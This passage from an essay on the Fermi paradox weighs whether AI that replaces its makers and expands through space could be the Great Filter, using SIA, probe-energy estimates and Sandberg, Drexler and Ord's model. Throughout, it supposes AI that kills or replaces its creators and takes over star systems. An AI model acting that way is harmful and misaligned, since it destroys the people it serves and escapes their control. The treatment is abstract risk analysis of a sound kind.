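This would take little energy. A 10-kilogram probe moving at 1% of the speed of light has a kinetic energy of 4.5 × 10^13 joules, which a square kilometre of solar panels in Earth's orbit would collect in less than a day. One launch a year for 10,000 years would be enough to reach each of the roughly 10,000 star systems within 100 light-years. If each probe built two or three more, there could be up to a billion of them after a few million years. They would spend most of their time dormant, limit their own copying and avoid planets with life.

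Nobody could see such an expansion from another galaxy, even if it moved at 1% of the speed of light. Live Science's *Superintelligent AI in space could explain the Fermi Paradox* therefore presents it as a way that a galaxy without waste heat could still be occupied.

Even slow, quiet probes would cross our galaxy in about 10 million years, so if an old civilization within range had sent them, we might expect to find some in the solar system. Ivliev thinks the simplest explanation for their absence is that no such civilization arose close enough to reach us, so the proposal also relies on civilizations being rare. Some probes could still be here, though, since nobody has thoroughly searched the Moon, the asteroids and other stable places for small, inactive objects.

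If all expansion were of this kind, we wouldn't need near-light speed to explain the empty sky, because the probes would be invisible at any speed. They also leave planets like ours alone, so we could infer almost nothing from our existence about how common they are. However, such an AI is hardly expansionary, so the visibility objection doesn't apply to it, just as it doesn't apply to an AI that stays at home.

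An AI could also use more energy without becoming conspicuous by enclosing only the dimmer stars. By one rough count that Lacki cites, stars brighter than the Sun produce about 97% of a galaxy's light. An AI could enclose all the others, which are most of the galaxy's stars, and intercept only about 3% of the light. Most of the searches above would miss that. Dim stars also last far longer than bright ones, so a patient AI might want them first. But it would still leave nearly all of the available energy unused for billions of years.

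The harder problem is that almost every expanding AI would have to show such restraint. Ivliev argues that advanced civilizations would not all stay at home, because their values would differ and even a small minority could seed a large region. The same argument applies to quietness. If 99 in 100 expanding AIs were quiet, AIs of all kinds could start expanding at 100 times the threshold rate. The remaining one in 100 would still convert whatever they reached, and whether we could see them coming would still depend on their speed.

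## Can an expanding AI be the Great Filter if its wave is rarely seen?

"Filter" can mean whatever ends a civilization, or whatever ensures that nothing from that civilization spreads. An expansionary AI could end every civilization that built one, but it can't be a filter in the second sense because the AI itself spreads.

Two commenters reached this point at the end of the 2012 thread under *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*. One argued that unfriendly AI could still be a great filter, just not the *only* one. A species that has got past one hard step isn't safe from the next, the commenter said, and AI might still be overwhelmingly likely to kill us. The other replied that this would be a disaster "by our lights" but would not stop something from Earth colonizing the galaxy, and that it was confusing to use one word both for what kills us and for what prevents colonization.

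We can keep them apart by splitting q, the share of human-stage civilizations that lead to an expander. Let d be the share that AI replaces, x the share of those AIs that expand, and y the share of the remaining civilizations that expand. Then

q = dx + (1 − d)y

The danger to the makers is d. The part of the Great Filter ahead of them depends only on q. In the table, half of the civilizations that AI does not replace go on to expand.

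| Share that AI replaces (d) | Share of those AIs that expand (x) | Share that lead to an expander (q) | Filter ahead, in powers of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | all | 99.5% | 0.002 |
| 99% | 1 in 100 | 1.5% | 1.8 |
| 99% | none | 0.5% | 2.3 |
| 1% | all | 50.5% | 0.3 |

The first row is the worst for the civilizations that build AI and has the weakest filter. Even in the third row, where AI destroys 99% of civilizations and never expands, it accounts for little more than two of the twenty powers of ten that Hanson estimated for the filter. To be most of the filter, AI would have to stop nearly every civilization and then almost never expand.

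Anyone who proposes AI as the filter must explain why the machines would stop. The best-known proposal is Michael Garrett's *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024), which assumes that civilizations arise in the Milky Way and develop AI early in their technical history. AI could then end or destabilize them before they settle other planets. That would explain why the civilizations don't spread, but the sky would stay empty only if their AI didn't spread either. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* similarly argues that a filter that comes after self-replicating probes is irrelevant to the Fermi paradox.

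Dougan (2026), in *The Great Filter hypothesis*, faces the same problem with a different filter, depopulation, in which contraception lets a species shrink until it dies out. Machines would take over more and more of the work, so Dougan has to explain why we don't see them colonizing the galaxy. Dougan suggests that they never become conscious and stop working once their makers are gone. But a probe doesn't need to be conscious to copy itself, any more than a bacterium does.

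A commenter in the 2012 thread thought the idea absurd because it replaces one unlikely coincidence, that all biological civilizations decline to colonize the galaxy, with another, that all robotic ones decline to. The comments on *The Great Filter is early, or AI is hard* contain a better case for it. One participant suggested that most dangerous AIs would be failed attempts at safe ones, and that careful builders would have given them goals confined to their own planet. When someone objected that energy is useful for almost any goal, the first participant replied that energy from other stars would arrive far too late to help with a job at home. That reply is convincing about energy, but an AI could still send out probes for security.

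Expanding AI acts as a filter on other worlds, because no new civilization can arise in space it has taken. But Hanson's estimate is based on stars we see in their natural state. An AI that had not yet reached those stars can't have kept them that way.

### Where the filter lies if AI usually expands

Suppose that AI nearly always replaces its makers and nearly always expands, so q is close to 1. Since α = γq, human-stage civilizations must then be about as rare as expanders. At the threshold rate, one would appear for every 2.5 billion galaxies per billion years. The Great Filter would then lie in our past, because something must have stopped almost all other matter from getting as far as we have.

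Counting stars instead of galaxies, and allowing five billion years, the threshold rate comes to roughly one expander per 10^19 stars. We can divide those 19 powers of ten between past and future:

| Share of human-stage civilizations that lead to an expander (q) | Human-stage civilizations at the threshold rate | Powers of ten behind us | Powers of ten ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| nearly all | 1 per 2.5 billion galaxies per billion years | 19 | 0 |
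| 1 in 100 | 1 per 25 million | 17 | 2 |
| 1 in a million | 1 per 2,500 | 13 | 6 |
| 1 in 2.5 billion | 1 per galaxy | 9.6 | 9.4 |

In the top row, every civilization could lose to its machines and most survivors would still see an empty sky, if the fronts are fast. The near-light-speed reply therefore lets AI be the usual fate of civilizations even in a universe that already contains more than a thousand expanders.

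However, the reply isn't essential to that picture. Speed matters only over a narrow range of rates, so near-light speed allows only about one more power of ten in a filter of 19 powers of ten.

### A late filter or an expanding AI

The formula for q shows why, as the 2012 post argued, confidence that the filter lies ahead should lower someone's confidence that expansionary AI is the main danger. The share of civilizations that an expanding AI replaces is dx, which can't be larger than q, so

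dx ≤ α/γ

If one human-stage civilization arises per galaxy per billion years, and expanders are at the threshold rate, at most one in 2.5 billion of those civilizations can end by producing an expanding AI, so something else must stop nearly all the others. A commenter concluded that anyone who believes in a late filter should expect an unidentified future danger that is much more likely than runaway AI. Another participant replied that the late filter was a big assumption, "both uncertain and decisive if made". Someone else agreed and suspected that a hidden factor makes civilizations rare.

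Stuart Armstrong put a similar argument into four sentences in *The Great Filter is early, or AI is hard*. Once somebody has developed AI, it could easily colonize the universe. The filter must therefore strike before a civilization can develop AI. If AI is easy, we could have built it already or be about to. So the filter is behind us, unless AI is hard. (Progress since 2014 has made "AI is hard" a less comfortable way out.)

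Commenters found several gaps:

- **Something surprising must be true.** If a filter exists, at least one thing we believe about life, technology or physics is probably wrong. "AI could easily colonize the universe" therefore needs much stronger support here than it would in an ordinary forecast.
- **Colonization might be the hard part.** A machine that crosses between stars has to live off its own supplies for a very long time and then start copying itself somewhere completely unfamiliar.
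- **The filter might strike on the verge of AI.** Civilizations could tend to die just before they develop it. Against this, another commenter pointed out that they probably don't all invent things in the same order, so few technologies would reliably come just before AI.

The second gap is the most serious for the near-light-speed reply too, because the reply needs colonization to be both possible and extremely fast.

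High speed doesn't weaken either argument if we count both our survival and our empty sky as evidence, because the chance of both together is the same at every speed. The assumption most favorable to the reply is that only the empty sky counts as evidence, and not our survival or our date of arrival. If we also accept any rate that leaves at least a 5% chance of an empty sky, expanders could be 100 times as common as the threshold when fronts move at 0.99 of light speed, and 1,000 times as common at 0.999.

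That makes a difference of only a factor of 100 to 1,000. With q near 1, there could still be only about one human-stage civilization per 2.5 million galaxies per billion years at the higher speed. To allow one per galaxy, fronts would have to travel within one part in 2.5 billion of light speed.

A commenter in the 2012 thread who had thought about the idea before saw this difficulty. They wrote that even 0.999 of light speed would be too slow, and that matter in space would pulverize the probes anyway. They preferred to bet on a civilization that had switched from atoms to light and so had no need to slow down. Another commenter objected that light can't compute on its own because beams pass through each other, then corrected themselves, saying that quantum theory allows an extremely slight interaction. The physicists the first commenter consulted were also sceptical, and nobody in the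 thread had a design.

### Grace's argument that the filter lies ahead

So far, we have no basis for dividing the filter between past and future. SIA provides one if we accept it, and Grace (2010) argues in *SIA doomsday* that it puts most of the filter ahead of us.

The example in *SIA doomsday* has three possible worlds, each with three planets and three stages of development. We are at the middle stage. In each world, one planet reaches the last stage, and the worlds differ only in the stage at which the other two stop.

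| Where the filter strikes | Planets that reach stage 1 | Planets that reach stage 2 (ours) | Planets that reach stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any life | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Before intelligent life | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Before space colonization | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The worlds start out equally likely. Weighting each by its number of inhabited stages gives odds of 3:5:7. We then learn that we are at stage 2, so we count only the planets that reach stage 2. This changes the odds to 1:1:3, giving the late-filter world a probability of three in five. With a realistic number of planets, the 3 would be replaced by an enormous number, and we could be almost certain that the filter was ahead of us.

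For a second example, suppose we know that one star in 10^10 produces an expander, but we have no idea how much of that improbability comes before our stage. We therefore give equal weight to each power of ten in the fraction of stars that reach our stage. SIA then multiplies the weight of each possibility by the number of civilizations like ours, so each power of ten counts ten times as much as the one below it. We end up 90% sure that more than one star in ten produces a human-stage civilization, and therefore that fewer than one in 10^9 of those civilizations expands.

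Hanson had adopted SIA partly because it blocks an older doomsday argument, which infers from our place in the order of human births that humanity will end fairly soon. In *Very Bad News*, he accepted Grace's reasoning, drastically raised his estimate of existential risk and became more eager to improve refuges.

Armstrong at first saw no flaw in the argument either, but later objected in *SIA won't doom you* that it ignores time. We know roughly how old the galaxy is, and any argument about the filter depends on dates. His objection is fair for the three-planet example, but including dates doesn't remove the effect. Olson and Ord include both the history of planet formation and when we arrived, and SIA still divides our confidence in each value of q by q.

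Grace's thesis, summarized in *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future*, argues that SSA and full non-indexical conditioning lead to basically the same conclusion as SIA, that the steps ahead are harder than we would otherwise think.

### What a low q means for AI

In *SIA says AI is no big threat*, Grace applies the argument to AI. If an AI from Earth is going to take over much of the reachable universe, then the entire filter must be behind us, and we would be roughly the first civilization in our past light cone to get this far. If no such AI is coming, there could be many civilizations in our position, which makes this case more likely under SIA.

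The shift can be large. Someone might start out thinking two possibilities equally likely. In the first, AI nearly always replaces its makers and expands, so q is 0.9. In the second, something stops all but one civilization in 1,000, so q is 0.001. After applying SIA, they would think the second 900 times as likely as the first.

Under SSA, Grace's answer depends on whether the reference class includes AIs. If it does, we should strongly expect *not* to cause such an explosion, because causing one would make us absurdly early among all observers. If it doesn't, we should strongly expect to cause one, because an explosion would explain why human history doesn't go on much longer.

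The title of Grace's post is broader than the argument supports. SIA counts against AI that *expands*. An AI that killed everyone and then broke down, or stayed in its own solar system, would lower q, so SIA would make it more likely. SIA also makes nuclear war, engineered diseases and a permanent loss of interest in space more likely, as long as civilizations everywhere face them.

Olson and Ord show that we can't attribute the whole shift to loss of interest. They write q as a product, q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ, of the chances of passing independent hurdles, such as surviving until the technology exists and then choosing to use it. Under SIA, we divide our confidence in each possible value of each chance by that value, so we become more pessimistic about all of them. Our view of which hurdle stops the most civilizations still depends on what we believed about each one beforehand.

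An AI that kills its makers and launches probes also counts as a success in their q. A launch from Earth by such an AI would cancel the pessimism about q that SIA implies, just as a human launch would.

### The simulation reply

Carl Shulman replies that anyone who follows SIA this far should also apply it to people in computer simulations. Xu and Shulman (2021) point out in *The Simulation Hypothesis undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* that Grace assumes people with our experiences exist only on planets whose civilizations haven't yet expanded into space. A civilization that controlled many galaxies could simulate vastly more such people than planets could supply.

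Suppose that simulators could produce a trillion times as many observers like us per galaxy as there would be in a universe full of doomed young civilizations. SIA would then favor expansion with simulations over Grace's late filter by a trillion to one, other things being equal. Doubting that simulations are possible does little to weaken this conclusion. A participant in the 2012 thread gave an example in which there is only a one in a million chance that such simulations exist, but if they do, simulated people outnumber real ones a billion to one. After applying SIA, we are still about 1,000 times as likely to be simulated as not.

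This changes what SIA implies about the filter. The number of simulated people is greatest when expanders have taken nearly all the resources in the universe, which requires about one expander for each region that a single civilization could reach. With that many expanders, the number is about the same whether human-stage civilizations are rare and usually expand, or common and rarely do. Xu concludes that SIA gives us no strong view about late filters in the unsimulated world. Similarly, SIA no longer implies doom in the Center on Long-Term Risk model when the model includes simulations of people like us.

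Grace's argument still works if we assume that we are *not* simulated, because the simulated people no longer count and SIA again favors a late filter. Someone might reasonably plan on that assumption, since our choices probably matter far more if we are at the start of a real history. But it is odd to rely on SIA for the late filter after setting aside the possibility that we are simulated, which is overwhelmingly likely under SIA.

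The simulation argument undermines the near-light-speed reply. If we are simulated, our sky shows whatever the simulators chose to put there, so we can't infer from its emptiness how fast anything spreads outside the simulation. Xu and Shulman don't endorse SIA, and their argument is probably best read as another reason to be wary of it.

### What the silence implies about AI on Earth

Without SIA, the Fermi silence tells us very little about our own future. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) explain why with a toy example in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*. The chance that a star produces a civilization is the product of nine unknown factors, each of which could be anything from 0 to 0.2. If all nine have their average value of 0.1, the chance is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilizations, and the probability that it has none is 3.7 × 10^-44.

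But we don't know that every factor is 0.1. If we draw each one at random from its range and repeat this many times, the galaxy comes out empty 21% of the time. A few small factors are enough to make civilizations very rare, and we miss this if we use only the best guess for each factor.

The real uncertainty is far wider than in the toy example, mainly because of the origin of life. Sandberg and colleagues write the share of suitable planets on which life begins as

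1 − e^(−λVt)

where λ is how often life starts in a given volume of suitable material per unit of time, V is the volume and t is the time available. The time is uncertain by about three powers of ten and the volume by at least 20. The rate is much worse. If life had to begin with a large molecule assembling by chance, a moderate difference in the size of that molecule could change the waiting time by an enormous factor. They conclude that λVt is uncertain by at least 200 powers of ten.

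They combine this with rough ranges for the other factors, including the share of civilizations that become detectable and how long those last. In their model, the average number of detectable civilizations in the galaxy is 27 million, yet there is a 52% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. Accounting for the lack of any sign of other civilizations raises the chance that we are alone in the galaxy to between 53% and 99.6%, and in the observable universe to between 39% and 85%. The low ends are based on failed searches for signals from nearby stars, and the high ends on the fact that nobody has settled our part of the galaxy.

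For AI, it matters most which factors change. Sandberg and colleagues find that the silence lowers the median estimate of how often life begins by a factor of between 7 and 10^37, depending on which observations they use, but lowers the median lifetime of a civilization by a factor of two at most. When we learn that a product is small, we should mostly lower our estimate of the factor we knew least about. They therefore call the silence only very weak evidence about whether we will soon go extinct.

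We can do a similar calculation for q. Suppose the rate of human-stage civilizations could be anywhere from 100 powers of ten below the threshold to 10 above it, with equal weight on each power. The fact that we haven't seen an expander or been displaced by one then favors q = 0.01 over q = 1 by a factor of only 1.02. If the range started just one power of ten below the threshold, the factor would be about 3.5. Sandberg and colleagues likewise say that their conclusion could fail if our uncertainty about the past steps spanned less than about seven powers of ten, or if we were radically uncertain about the share of civilizations that become detectable.

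A commenter on *AI X-risk is a possible solution to the Fermi Paradox* complained that this amounts to claiming there may be a filter somewhere, when the question is what the filter is. The commenter also thought that life's early start on Earth suggests that life begins easily, unless it arrived from elsewhere. Sandberg and colleagues give that evidence less weight, because observers can only find themselves on planets where life began in time to produce them. The complaint about the filter is fair if we want to know which step is hard. But the hard step could easily be in our past, so the silence doesn't require a future disaster, even if we can't identify the step.

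The silence is also weak evidence about AI in particular because, from another galaxy, an AI that has replaced its makers may look much the same as makers who still control their machines. If both are equally likely to expand (x = y), d drops out of the formula for q, and an empty sky is just as likely whether AI replaced every civilization or none. An empty sky could be evidence against a high d only to the extent that AIs are more likely to expand than their makers, and wide uncertainty about the origin of life would leave even that effect very small.

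SIA would make the silence much stronger evidence. In the example where the silence favors q = 0.01 over q = 1 by a factor of 1.02, SIA raises the factor to 100, because it rejects the very low rates of human-stage civilizations that made the silence unsurprising. So anyone who wants to use the silence as strong evidence that AI from Earth won't expand needs SIA or something like it, as well as an answer to Shulman.
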